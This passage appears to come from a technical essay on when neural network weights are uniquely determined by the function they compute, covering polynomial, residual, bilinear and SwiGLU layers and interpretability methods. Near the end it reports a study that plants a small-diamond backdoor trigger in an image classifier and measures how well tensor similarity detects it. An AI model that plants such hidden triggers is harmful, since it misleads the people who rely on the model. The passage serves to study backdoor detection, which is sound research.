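A specific layer always loses uniqueness if a unit has no output weights or if two units have parallel weight vectors. For example, if the second unit's weight vector is twice the first's in a layer with a squaring activation, the second unit's square is four times as large, and only b₁ + 4b₂ affects the output. For very high powers, nothing else destroys uniqueness. If a layer has no such units, the Kruskal ranks of B and Aᵀ are at least 1 and 2, so the inequality holds whenever r ≥ 2d₁ − 1. This works for any given weights, not just generic ones. But 2048 units require a power of 4095, so the result is of little use for layers that people would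 want to train.

### Several layers

A deep polynomial network alternates matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_L with powers. Each hidden layer keeps the permutations and scalings that powers always allow.

If two consecutive weight matrices are not identifiable as a two-layer network, the whole network isn't identifiable either, because we can swap in different weights for that pair without changing the network's output. If the converse held, we could check a deep network pair by pair. Usevich and colleagues claimed the converse in the submitted version of their paper, but later found a mistake in the proof and withdrew the claim.

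Their counterexample has widths (2, 3, 3, 1) and cubic activations in both hidden layers. Both pairs of consecutive matrices satisfy the Kruskal condition, with right-hand sides of 3 and 2.5. The network has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 weights, and removing one scale for each of the six hidden units leaves 12 parameters. But the network computes a homogeneous polynomial of degree 9 in two variables, which has only 10 coefficients. These can't determine 12 parameters, so infinitely many choices of the parameters give the same polynomial.

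The second pair is identifiable as a network with three free inputs, but here its three inputs are all functions of just two variables. The corrected *localization theorem* accounts for this by assigning each hidden layer a two-layer network with the same power, hidden width and number of outputs, but with only as many inputs as the narrowest layer up to that point. If all of these small networks are finitely identifiable, so is the deep network. In the counterexample, the second small network has widths (2, 3, 1) and isn't identifiable when the power is 3.

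The proof uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's function with respect to its weights. A network is finitely identifiable for generic weights if its Jacobian has the largest rank that the rescalings permit. The Jacobian's rank is the same for almost all weights and lower for the rest, so it is enough to find one set of weights, however artificial, that reaches the largest permitted rank.

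Usevich and colleagues add one layer at a time. They choose the earlier matrices so that m inputs pass through without mixing and become pure powers x₁ᴿ, …, x_mᴿ, where m is the narrowest width so far. The last two matrices then act on these powers like an ordinary two-layer network with m inputs, and the identifiability of that network provides the missing rank.

Consequently, networks whose layers never get wider are finitely identifiable if the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least 2. Squaring activations are enough in every layer if the network has at least two outputs, but with a single output the last activation has to be at least a cube. This settles a conjecture from earlier work. The result also holds with biases if there are at least two outputs, which can be shown by treating the constant 1 as an additional input and carrying it through the network.

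Networks that narrow and then widen again, such as autoencoders, are more restricted. If the narrowest layer has 8 units and the activation function squares its input, the simple condition allows later hidden layers of up to 14 units, and the stronger theorem allows up to 28.

These results show only that the number of solutions is finite, not that there is just one. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that generic deep networks that satisfy the conditions of their theorem are unique up to permutation and scaling. In a footnote, they mention a newer preprint that claims to prove this and more.

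### One function, two readings

For special weights, a deep network can have more than one solution even if every pair of consecutive matrices is unique. Usevich and colleagues give an example with widths (2, 2, 2, 2) and squares in both hidden layers. The outputs are

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

There are two ways to compute them:

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | x₁, x₂ | x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ |
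| Second hidden layer | x₁² + x₂², x₁² − x₂² | x₁² + x₂², 2x₁x₂ |
| First output | square of the first unit | square of the first unit |
| Second output | square of the second unit | difference of the two squares |

The second column works because (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)².

The first-layer units of the two solutions are 45 degrees apart. As with the four ReLU neurons, the input (1, 0) activates one unit in the first solution and two in the second. Someone inspecting the networks would report detectors for x₁ and x₂ in the first and for their sum and difference in the second, although both networks give the same output for every input.

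This can happen even though the last two matrices are unique as a pair, because that uniqueness holds only for fixed outputs of the first hidden layer. With x₁² and x₂² as its inputs, no unit in the second hidden layer can compute 2x₁x₂ unless we also change the first layer.

How special do the weights have to be? For this small architecture, we can work it out completely when all three matrices are invertible. Choose the coordinates of the input and the output so that W₁ and W₃ are identities, and let W₂ have rows (a, b) and (c, d). The second-layer units are then

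u = ax₁² + bx₂² and v = cx₁² + dx₂².

Any other solution must use second-layer units whose squares are combinations su² + tv². If s and t are both nonzero, this combination is a product of two different linear functions of x₁² and x₂². Such a product is the square of a polynomial only if it is a multiple of x₁²x₂². For that, the other coefficients have to vanish:

sa² + tc² = 0 and sb² + td² = 0.

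Together these give a²d² = b²c², and since W₂ is invertible, ad = −bc. So if ad + bc ≠ 0, the network is unique up to permutation and scaling. If ad + bc = 0, there is exactly one other solution with real weights. (In that case ab and cd have opposite signs. Whichever of u and v has two coefficients of the same sign can be paired with x₁x₂, and two real squares then produce both.)

In the example, a = b = c = 1 and d = −1, so the equation holds. Random weights satisfy it with probability zero, which agrees with the conjecture. But it is only one equation, and weights that nearly satisfy it are nearly ambiguous. If we change d to −0.99, the second output becomes

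x₁⁴ − 1.98x₁²x₂² + 0.9801x₂⁴.

The solution with units x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ no longer computes this exactly, but each of its coefficients is within 0.02 of the correct value.

Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, studies the same example with complex weights and no biases. In that setting, the example has exactly three solutions. The third has first-layer units x₁ + ix₂ and x₁ − ix₂, which require complex weights.

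Graziani studies the shape of the set of functions that an architecture can compute, which can be pictured as a curved surface in the space of all polynomials. The surface has singularities, i.e. points where it isn't smooth. In every case worked out before, the singular points were functions that a smaller network could also compute. In the example, however, all units are active, no two are redundant, and the Jacobian has full rank at every solution. The function is singular because several sheets of the surface cross there, one for each solution, so the singularity can't be detected from any single set of weights.

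Such exceptional functions also exist at widths above 2. Graziani constructs three solutions for the same function in every fully connected network that squares twice in a row, provided that all hidden layers and the output have the same width, which must be at least 2, and the input is at least as wide. Exact calculations confirmed that the function is singular for nineteen such architectures.

The construction needs a combination of two squares to be a third square, like u² − v² = (2x₁x₂)² in the example. A polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem rules this out for cubes and higher powers. Graziani conjectures that exceptional singularities disappear once all the powers are large enough, at least after one removes redundant linear layers. However, they can also occur in networks with only one hidden layer. With three inputs, 14 hidden units, one output and eighth powers, such a network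 can compute a certain polynomial using either of two disjoint sets of units.

### Skip connections

Most modern networks add a layer's input to its output. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, prove that this removes most of the remaining freedom in polynomial networks. Their networks have the same width throughout, and each layer computes

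h ← h + σ(Wh + b),

where σ is a polynomial that acts on each coordinate separately.

If σ has degree at least 5 and generic coefficients, a generic network of this kind has no other solution, so even the order of the units is fixed. If σ is a pure power x^r, the only other solutions come from flipping the sign of a unit's incoming weights and bias, which is possible only when r is even. This holds for r ≥ 3 with biases and for r ≥ 2 without them.

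The copy of h rules out permutations of the units, and it rules out scaling for the same reason. Swapping units 1 and 2 in a plain network swaps two entries of its hidden vector, and the next matrix can swap them back. Here the units' outputs have already been added to h₁ and h₂, so if the units are swapped but h₁ and h₂ aren't, no later matrix can undo the swap.

The proof is short. Take σ(t) = t³ and suppose that two networks agree on every input. A coordinate of the last layer's output is p³ + h in one network and q³ + k in the other, where p and q are what the activation receives. Let p have degree R. Then h and k have degree at most R, and therefore so does

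p³ − q³ = (p − q)(p² + pq + q²).

But the highest-degree parts of p and q have to be equal, so the second bracket has degree 2R. The product can have degree at most R only if p = q, and so h = k too. The vectors that enter the last layer are then the same in both networks, so one can remove that layer and repeat the argument on the one before it.

Dahlgren and colleagues compare this result with those for plain networks. For generic polynomial activations without biases, the best existing theorem requires a degree of at least 10d² − 9d + 4 for width d. At width 10, the required degree is 914, compared to 5 with skip connections. This requirement is probably so high because of a weakness in the proof, and plain networks may well be identifiable at much lower degrees.

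The result doesn't transfer directly to the MLPs in transformers, which have a second matrix between the activation and the residual stream. That matrix can undo a permutation of the units before anything is added to h, and it can also undo a rescaling if the activation is a power. A block that computes h + B(Ah)² has the same rotational freedom as the sum of squares if all its units write to the same direction with equal weight.

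### Generic weights and trained weights

Apart from the worked examples, the guarantees for deep networks in this section hold for generic weights. Kruskal's inequality can in principle be checked for a given layer, but computing the Kruskal rank of a large matrix is infeasible in general because it involves every subset of columns. No comparable check exists for a deep network without skip connections, because uniqueness of every pair doesn't guarantee uniqueness of the whole network.

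Random initial weights are generic, but there are reasons to doubt that trained weights are. The simplest is that a network can have more units than it needs. Usevich and colleagues prove that if a hidden layer has one more unit than a function needs, the network can compute that function in infinitely many ways. Their proof gives the extra unit zero input weights, so its output weights can be anything.

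Such a dead unit is easy to spot, but the other solutions needn't contain one. Consider again the outputs x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂², now in a layer with three inputs and three units. Widths (3, 3, 2) pass the Kruskal condition with squares, so almost every layer of this shape is identifiable. But this function ignores x₃ and needs only two units, and with three units we can also write it as

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²
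x₁² − x₂² = 2x₁² − ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)².

All three units are active and no two are parallel. In fact any three directions in the plane of x₁ and x₂ will do, as long as no two are parallel. The architecture passes the theorem, but a layer trained on this function would have no particular units to find. (Trained networks with spare units often contain duplicate features, which raises the same problem.)

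Training may also favor such functions. Graziani describes a view from singular learning theory that singularities can attract the weights during training and so bias it regardless of the data. The known singularities are mostly functions of smaller networks, where spare units destroy uniqueness. Earlier work that Graziani cites shows that, under some assumptions, these functions are critical points of the training loss for a non-negligible set of datasets. This is a reason to think trained weights could be non-generic, but it doesn't establish how often they are. Whether the same result holds for the exceptional singularities, whose units are all in use, is an open question.

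Training probably never lands exactly on a set of measure zero, because it starts from random weights and takes finitely many steps. But landing close to one matters too, as it did for LeakyReLU with a slope close to 1. If a layer computes x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + 1.01x₂², its units are unique. If we rotate them by 45 degrees and give both the weight 1.005 in the second output, the first output is still exact and each coefficient of the second is off by only 0.005.

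## Bilinear and gated layers

A squaring unit multiplies one projection of the input by itself. A bilinear unit multiplies two different projections, so a layer of r such units computes

f(x) = D((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. There are now two first factors, W and V, and each unit has two weight vectors, w and v. Many current language models use a close relative called SwiGLU, which applies the Swish function (another name for SiLU) to Wx before multiplying. Wx is then called the gate and Vx the value. We start with the bilinear version because its algebra is simpler.

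### The test with two inputs

Write u = Wx and v = Vx. If we replace W with AW and V with CV, the second factor can cancel the change when some invertible B satisfies

(Au) ⊙ (Cv) = B(u ⊙ v) for all u and v.

Row i of this equation is

(Aᵢ₁u₁ + … + Aᵢᵣuᵣ)(Cᵢ₁v₁ + … + Cᵢᵣvᵣ) = Bᵢ₁u₁v₁ + … + Bᵢᵣuᵣvᵣ.

The right side contains only products of matching coordinates, so A_ij C_ik must be zero whenever j and k differ. Since A is invertible, its row i has a nonzero entry, say in column j. Then row i of C is zero outside column j, and its entry in column j is nonzero because C is invertible. The same argument with A and C swapped shows that row i of A is also zero outside column j. So A and C are monomial matrices with the same permutation.

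We can rescale a unit's w and v independently if we adjust its column of D to compensate. For example, tripling w, halving v, and multiplying the column of D by 2/3 leaves the layer's output unchanged. A layer with 2048 units therefore has 4096 continuous dimensions of gauge freedom, twice as many as a ReLU layer of the same width.

Exchanging w and v within a single unit is also a symmetry, because (w·x)(v·x) = (v·x)(w·x). No choice of A and C describes this exchange, since it moves weights between W and V. To include it, we can let each branch receive any linear combination of the entries of u and v. For each row i, a product of two linear functions must then equal Bᵢ₁u₁v₁ + … + Bᵢᵣuᵣvᵣ. A sum of two or more of these terms doesn't factor, because as a quadratic form it has rank at least 4, while a product of two linear functions has rank at most 2. So each row has only one term, and its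 u_k v_k factors only into multiples of u_k and v_k, in either order. The only symmetries are therefore permutations, two scalings per unit, the exchange, and their combinations.

### One output and several

Particular weights can allow much more, as they did with squares. Take a layer with two units and one output, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. For every number t,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + t x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − t x₂).

At t = 100, the two units mostly cancel each other, like the components of a sheared low-rank pair. Deleting the first unit removes x₁x₂ at t = 0 but x₁x₂ + 100x₂x₃ at t = 100.

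The reason is that a single output with equal weights is the dot product of u and v, and

u·v = (Au)·(A⁻ᵀv)

for every A in GL(r). Attention scores have the same freedom when nothing stands between queries and keys. Here there is even more of it, because u and v come from the same x and can mix with each other. If the 2r weight vectors are linearly independent, the freedom is the group O(r, r) from the previous section, which has 2r² − r dimensions. For the two units in the example this is 6, and only 2 of them are rescalings.

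The freedom disappears if the layer outputs x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ separately. If two units produce both outputs, each unit must be a combination s x₁x₂ + t x₃x₄, which factors into two linear forms only if s or t is zero. The units are therefore unique up to order, scale and exchange of the two factors within each unit.

Separate outputs don't always fix the hidden basis. If the units are x₁x₂ and x₁x₃, every combination of them factors, because s x₁x₂ + t x₁x₃ = x₁(s x₂ + t x₃). The units x₁(x₂ + x₃) and x₁(x₂ − x₃) can therefore produce the same outputs, for any number of outputs. In general, k units with the same w compute w·x times a plain low-rank pair, so any matrix in GL(k) can mix them without changing the outputs if the output weights are adjusted to match.

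### Why Kruskal's condition doesn't settle it

The weights of a bilinear layer form a tensor

T = d₁ ⊗ w₁ ⊗ v₁ + … + dᵣ ⊗ wᵣ ⊗ vᵣ,

where d_h is column h of D. This looks like a job for Kruskal's theorem on CP decompositions, but the theorem only tells us when T determines the units. The layer's function doesn't determine T. It feeds the same x into both input positions, and xᵀMx = xᵀMᵀx for every matrix M, so only the part of T that is symmetric in the two inputs has any effect. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, make this point for bilinear layers and generalize it to polynomials of any degree.

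For example, let W, V and D all be the 2 by 2 identity, so that the outputs are x₁² and x₂². All three matrices have Kruskal rank 2, and the sum of 6 is exactly what the theorem requires. T therefore has only one decomposition. But for every number c,

x₁² = (x₁ − c x₂)(x₁ + c x₂) + c² x₂²,

so infinitely many pairs of bilinear units give the same two outputs. (A layer restricted to squares would have had only one solution.)

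Kruskal's theorem cannot be applied to the symmetrized T of any bilinear layer. Symmetrizing turns each unit into two rank-one terms, d ⊗ w ⊗ v and d ⊗ v ⊗ w, which share the vector d, so the matrix of output vectors has Kruskal rank 1. The other two matrices have Kruskal rank at most 2r each. The three ranks therefore sum to at most 4r + 1, but the theorem requires at least 4r + 2 for 2r terms.

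The solution is to keep the two terms together. Each unit contributes d times one symmetric matrix of rank at most 2, and the tensor literature studies such sums as *decompositions into rank-(L, L, 1) terms*, here with L = 2. A uniqueness result for them follows from the eigenvalue argument that we used for squares. Suppose that all 2r weight vectors are linearly independent and no two columns of D are parallel or zero. To keep the notation simple, let the input have exactly 2r dimensions. Pick two combinations of the outputs in which the units have different ratios of weights, ρ₁, …, ρᵣ, and let M₁ and M₂ be their symmetric matrices. Then

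M₁⁻¹M₂ = F⁻¹ diag(ρ₁, ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₂, …) F,

where the rows of F are the weight vectors w₁, v₁, w₂, v₂ and so on. Each ratio appears twice, so the function determines a plane for each unit rather than individual directions. Within that plane the product (w·x)(v·x) factors in only one way, which recovers w and v up to scale and exchange.

This covers layers with at most half as many units as inputs. Transformers usually have several times more units than inputs, so we need a different argument.

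If the layer has at least as many outputs as units and the columns of D are independent, then, as with squares, whether the hidden basis is fixed depends only on whether the span of the units' quadratic forms contains any other products of two linear functions. For generic weights, it contains none if n inputs feed at most (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 units, by a standard result in algebraic geometry (the generalized trisecant lemma). With 512 inputs, the limit is 130,305 units.

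With three inputs the limit is 1, and a layer with two units can have more than one solution. Suppose the outputs are x₁² − x₃² and x₂² − x₃². Both factor, and so does their difference, x₁² − x₂², which gives three possible units. Any two of them can produce both outputs. Almost every layer with this shape has exactly three solutions, so it is finitely identifiable but not identifiable.

Neither argument covers a layer with 512 inputs, 2048 units and 512 outputs, a typical transformer shape. Its function has about 67 million coefficients, and only 3.1 million parameters remain after we remove the scales, so counting gives no reason to expect extra solutions. But the count doesn't prove uniqueness, and apparently no one has proved it for this shape. Trained weights could also violate the conditions, for instance if many units have nearly the same w.

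### Adding Swish to the gate

A SwiGLU layer computes

f(x) = D(σ(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), where σ(t) = t · sigmoid(t).

Let a be row i of A and c row i of C. The test now requires

σ(a·u)(c·v) = Bᵢ₁σ(u₁)v₁ + … + Bᵢᵣσ(uᵣ)vᵣ.

Comparing the coefficients of v_k gives c_k σ(a·u) = B_ik σ(u_k). If c_k isn't zero, σ(a·u) depends on u_k alone, so a_k is the only nonzero entry of a. This can hold for only one k, so c also has only one nonzero entry. The gate must then satisfy σ(αt) = bσ(t), and we already know that Swish does so only for α = b = 1.

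Mixing the branches doesn't help either. The right side is linear in v, so the gate can't contain v, and it is zero when v = 0, so the value branch can't contain u. In particular, w and v can no longer be swapped.

| Layer | Scale of w | Scale of v | Exchange of w and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| bilinear | any nonzero | any nonzero | yes |
| ReGLU (ReLU on the gate) | any positive | any nonzero | no |
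| SwiGLU | 1 | any nonzero | no |

So a SwiGLU neuron has a well-defined gate, and we can ask how strongly an input opens it. But the sign and size of the neuron's activation are arbitrary, because we can multiply v by −5 and divide the neuron's column of D by −5 without changing the layer's output. A GELU neuron's activation, by contrast, has a definite sign and scale.

Two papers design optimizers around different parts of this group. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, use the permutations. Muon's updates treat all rotated axes alike, but a SwiGLU layer has a specific set of axes, its neurons, so they add a normalization that acts on each neuron's weights separately. This further lowered the validation loss in their dense language models. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, counts SwiGLU's rescaling among the continuous symmetries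 along which Adam drifts, and builds an optimizer that treats those directions separately. In a 12-layer language model trained well past the point of fitting its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67, compared with 5.88 for AdamW. The optimizer handles several symmetries, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of SwiGLU's rescaling.

Particular weights can restore the freedom that the Swish removes. Since σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, two neurons with opposite gates, the same v and opposite output weights add up to

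σ(w·x)(v·x) − σ(−w·x)(v·x) = (w·x)(v·x),

which is a bilinear unit. Its w and v can trade places again, and two such pairs with the same output direction have the freedom of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Neurons that share a gate can also mix, just as bilinear units with the same w can.

The Swish can also be removed gradually. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced σ with t · sigmoid(βt) in the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. At β = 1 this is the original Swish, and at β = 0 it is t/2, which makes the layer bilinear. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than in a control that kept its Swish. When they trained small models from scratch, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU version 1.321 after the same number of epochs, but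 their losses were nearly equal after the same training time. So removing the Swish seems to affect the loss little at these sizes, although it adds gauge freedom.

### Reading a bilinear layer through eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues wanted bilinear layers because one can analyze them without looking at hidden units at all. Choose an output direction p, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5. The layer's output along p is a quadratic form,

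p·f(x) = xᵀQx,

where Q, the *interaction matrix*, is the symmetric part of the sum of (p·d_h) w_h v_hᵀ over all units. Its eigendecomposition gives

p·f(x) = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …,

with perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on. Each term is the contribution of one input direction, and the terms don't interact. Q depends only on the layer's function, so no permutation, scaling or mixing of hidden units can change the result.

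The first tests of this method used image classifiers with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output. For handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues differed much from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal top stroke in two positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. For pictures of clothing, the main eigenvectors detect edges, such as those along the gap between trouser legs.

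In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper on the same method, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit was enough for the model to stay within 1% of its full accuracy.

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on a task with a known answer, where the labels depended on whether an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The model had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the handwritten 1. Squaring suits this task unusually well because the result is large for both an image and its negative. They also used eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to an image, pushed the model towards a chosen wrong digit. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than scrambled versions did, so the eigenvector directions do affect the model's behavior.

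In language models it is less obvious which output directions to choose. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they chose a direction that becomes active after words like "not" and promotes words like "good". Its interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The two corresponding terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the direction's activation, or 0.76 on only the inputs where the direction was active.

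They say they cherry-picked this example, but they also tested many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75 on active inputs. The correlation depends strongly on the autoencoder. In one comparison, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely improved. So the low rank depends partly on the chosen output directions, not just on the layer.

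### What fixes the eigenvectors

A single output doesn't determine a unique set of directions, so the eigenvector method chooses one by requiring the directions to be perpendicular. Considering all the outputs together could have made the units unique without this convention. The eigenvectors for two different digits generally aren't perpendicular to each other, and the layer computes both digits' outputs from shared units that needn't be perpendicular either.

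Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how we measure lengths in the input space. The function x₁x₂ shows why this matters:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The eigenvectors of the interaction matrix point along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the previous layer stores 2x₁ instead of x₁, and the bilinear layer halves the matching weights, the model computes the same thing, but the eigenvectors now correspond to 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. The factors x₁ and x₂ stay the same up to scale.

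The image classifiers have this problem because no operation separates the embedding from the bilinear layer, so any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them. This changes the eigenvectors, even in pixel space. In practice, weight decay should remove most of the ambiguity, since its optimum fixes the embedding up to a rotation, and a rotation doesn't change the eigenvectors in pixel space. This may help explain why Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found cosine similarities of about 0.9 between the leading eigenvectors of separately trained models. The agreement is good evidence that the models learned similar functions, but it doesn't show that perpendicular directions are the right way to divide those functions into parts.

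This is less of a problem in a transformer with RMSNorm, where the only remaining freedom is rotation, which turns the eigenvectors along with everything else. But we still have to decide whether to fold the normalization's gains into W and V before computing the eigenvectors, and this choice generally changes the result when the gains are unequal.

The softmax at the end of a classifier causes another ambiguity, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the output probabilities unchanged. We can therefore add the same quadratic form to all ten digit scores, which changes every interaction matrix but no prediction. The difference between two scores stays the same, and Pearce and colleagues used such a difference in the test with the hidden target.

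For the "not good" feature, I think factoring is more natural than the eigenvectors. Let p and q be the coordinates of the input along the two main eigenvectors. Then

0.62p² − 0.66q² = (0.79p + 0.81q)(0.79p − 0.81q)

up to rounding, which is a single bilinear unit. Its two weight vectors are almost perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues describe the feature as an AND gate that needs both a negation and a negative sentiment, and they found that sentiment alone activates the two eigenvectors about equally, so that the terms cancel. This is what we'd expect if one factor measures negation and the other measures sentiment. The eigenvectors would then be the sum and difference of the two concepts.

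Squaring also makes it easy for an eigenvector to combine unrelated things, because (e·x)² is large whether e·x is strongly positive or strongly negative. In the earlier paper, the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector for the digit 1 represent 1s with different slants.

### Comparing functions instead of weights

If we only want to know whether two bilinear layers do the same thing, we don't need to choose a basis. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define a *tensor similarity* that depends on each layer's symmetrized tensor. For layers without biases, the simplest version uses the inner product

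⟨f, f′⟩ = tr D[(WW′ᵀ) ⊙ (VV′ᵀ) + (WV′ᵀ) ⊙ (VW′ᵀ)]D′ᵀ

and divides it by √(⟨f, f⟩⟨f′, f′⟩), as in an ordinary cosine. The second term in the brackets accounts for the exchange of w and v. The result is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. Another version equals the similarity of the two layers' outputs averaged over Gaussian inputs, but one can compute it without running either layer.

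Tensor similarity also accounts for the special symmetries of particular weights. The two versions of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with t = 0 and t = 3 have a tensor similarity of 1, although the cosine between their flattened weight vectors is 0.5.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a backdoor. They trained a one-layer bilinear model on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with some images that had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. The model learned to answer 9 in 96% of cases when it saw the diamond. To measure how clearly each method detects the change, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same phase and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from different phases:

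| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| raw weights | 0.15 |
| tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

Outputs on images with the diamond give the clearest signal, but computing them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity doesn't require that knowledge, and it can also show which digit changed.

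These checkpoints come from a single training run, in which neurons are unlikely to change places, so a second experiment is more relevant to the question of gauge freedom. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues isolated the change that occurs as a model learns the digit 9, then looked for it in another model trained from a different random seed. The change appeared and disappeared at the right stages of training, even though the neurons of the two models don't correspond.

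The guarantee is weaker for deep networks. Symmetrizing the tensor of a whole deep network takes too much computation, so the method symmetrizes each layer separately. Suppose two networks, each with two bilinear layers, compute x₁²x₂². One computes x₁² and x₂² and multiplies them, while the other computes x₁x₂ twice and multiplies the copies. The layer-by-layer recursion for bilinear networks gives these identical functions a similarity of 0 because the networks' first layers have nothing in common. A similarity of 1 still implies that the functions agree up to a positive factor, but a low similarity doesn't imply that they differ. The low score could be defended because the two networks work differently inside, but the measure would then no longer test only whether functions are equivalent.

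### Bilinear autoencoders

The same algebra can describe a model's activations as well as its weights. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, train autoencoders whose dictionary entries, or latents, are quadratic forms zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx. The decoder reuses the matrices Wᵢ to reconstruct all pairwise products of the activations, xxᵀ, as the sum of zᵢWᵢ. If we flatten xxᵀ into a vector X and stack the flattened matrices Wᵢ as the rows of 𝒲, the reconstruction is

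𝒲ᵀ𝒲X.

Both factors here are the same matrix, 𝒲, with no operation between them. Replacing 𝒲 with O𝒲 for any orthogonal O leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The reconstruction error is therefore the same for the latents and for rotated mixtures of them, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

Dooms and colleagues do this with a sparsity penalty, which favors latents that are strongly active on few inputs, and, in two of their three versions, a limit on the form of Wᵢ. An *atomic* latent is a single square (w·x)², a *composite* latent combines a few squares, and a *quadratic* latent can have any rank. In tests on the 0.8-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version the highest. Five dimensions captured most of a typical composite latent, but most quadratic latents used nearly all dimensions. This means training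 didn't find the simple latents without the limit on Wᵢ.

Dooms and colleagues then compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. After one-to-one matching, individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%. The spaces the latents spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. They conclude that finding the true decomposition matters less than finding one that is interpretable and still reconstructs well.

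For quadratic latents that seems right, because only the sparsity penalty opposes their rotation. Atomic latents are more puzzling, because a mixture of squares is usually not a square. Two atomic autoencoders with exactly the same space should therefore generally have the same latents, just as a squaring layer with enough outputs generally has unique units. But the spaces had only 90% agreement, and even a small difference can allow quite different squares that fit almost as well. The autoencoders also had different penalties and may have stopped at different local optima.

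In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) tried another way to choose between rotations. They trained on the sum of the reconstruction errors from the first latent alone, the first two together, and so on. A rotation that mixes an important latent with an unimportant one worsens the reconstructions from the first few latents, so training should avoid it. They point out that this gives an ordering like the SVD's, and that both orderings are conventions.

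## Compressed layers with an activation between the low-rank factors

An MLP computes Dσ(Wx), where W is the input matrix, σ is the activation, and D is the output matrix. Replacing W with a low-rank product BA makes the layer smaller. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those to the neurons. The layer then has two inner spaces, one for the rank components and one for the neurons, and the activation fixes coordinates only in the space where it acts.

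### Two places for one activation

Take a pair with two inputs, two rank components and three outputs. A is the identity, and the rows of B are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Now shear the space between the factors, so that A computes (x₁ − 3x₂, x₂) and the rows of B become (1, 3), (0, 1) and (1, 4). The product BA stays the same. On the input (2, 1), the two versions give:

| Version | Rank components | Output with ReLU after B | Output with ReLU between A and B |
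|---|---|---|---|
| original | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) |
| sheared | (−1, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 4) |

When the ReLU comes after B, as in σ(BAx), the shear changes only the rank components, and the output stays the same. Any other R in GL(2) would also leave the output unchanged. The three neurons are much less free, because the next matrix D can undo a reordering or positive rescaling of them, but generally can't undo mixing.

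When the ReLU is between the factors, as in Bσ(Ax), the shear changes the output, and no other choice of B restores the original output. The original outputs bend only along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, but the first sheared unit bends along x₁ = 3x₂. Removing that bend would require setting that unit's weights in B to zero, and then the output wouldn't depend on x₁ at all.

Moving the activation into the pair also frees the neurons. The MLP becomes DBσ(Ax), and nothing stands between B and D.

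Compression can weaken the guarantee for neurons even when the activation stays where it was, because the neurons in σ(BAx) depend on the input only through the r entries of Ax. With a squaring activation and 512 inputs, a bottleneck of rank 32 lowers the earlier limit on the number of neurons from 131,328 to 528, which is fewer than the 2048 neurons of a typical MLP. At rank one without biases, Ax is a single number t and every ReLU neuron is a multiple of ReLU(t) or ReLU(−t), so only two neurons are distinct up to scale.

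### Full rank is enough

The test on φ can miss symmetries that hold only for particular weights, such as the rotation of the four ReLU neurons in the plane. But it finds every symmetry of Bσ(Ax) as long as A and B both have full rank r and σ isn't constant.

Suppose that Bφ(Ax) = B′φ(A′x) for every x, and that all four factors have rank r. If Ax = 0, then all multiples of x give the same output, and since the columns of B′ are independent, they also give the same φ(A′x). If some entry of A′x were nonzero, scaling x would make that entry take every real value, and σ would have to be constant. So A′x = 0. Since A and A′ have equal rank, they have the same null space, and A′ = RA for some invertible R.

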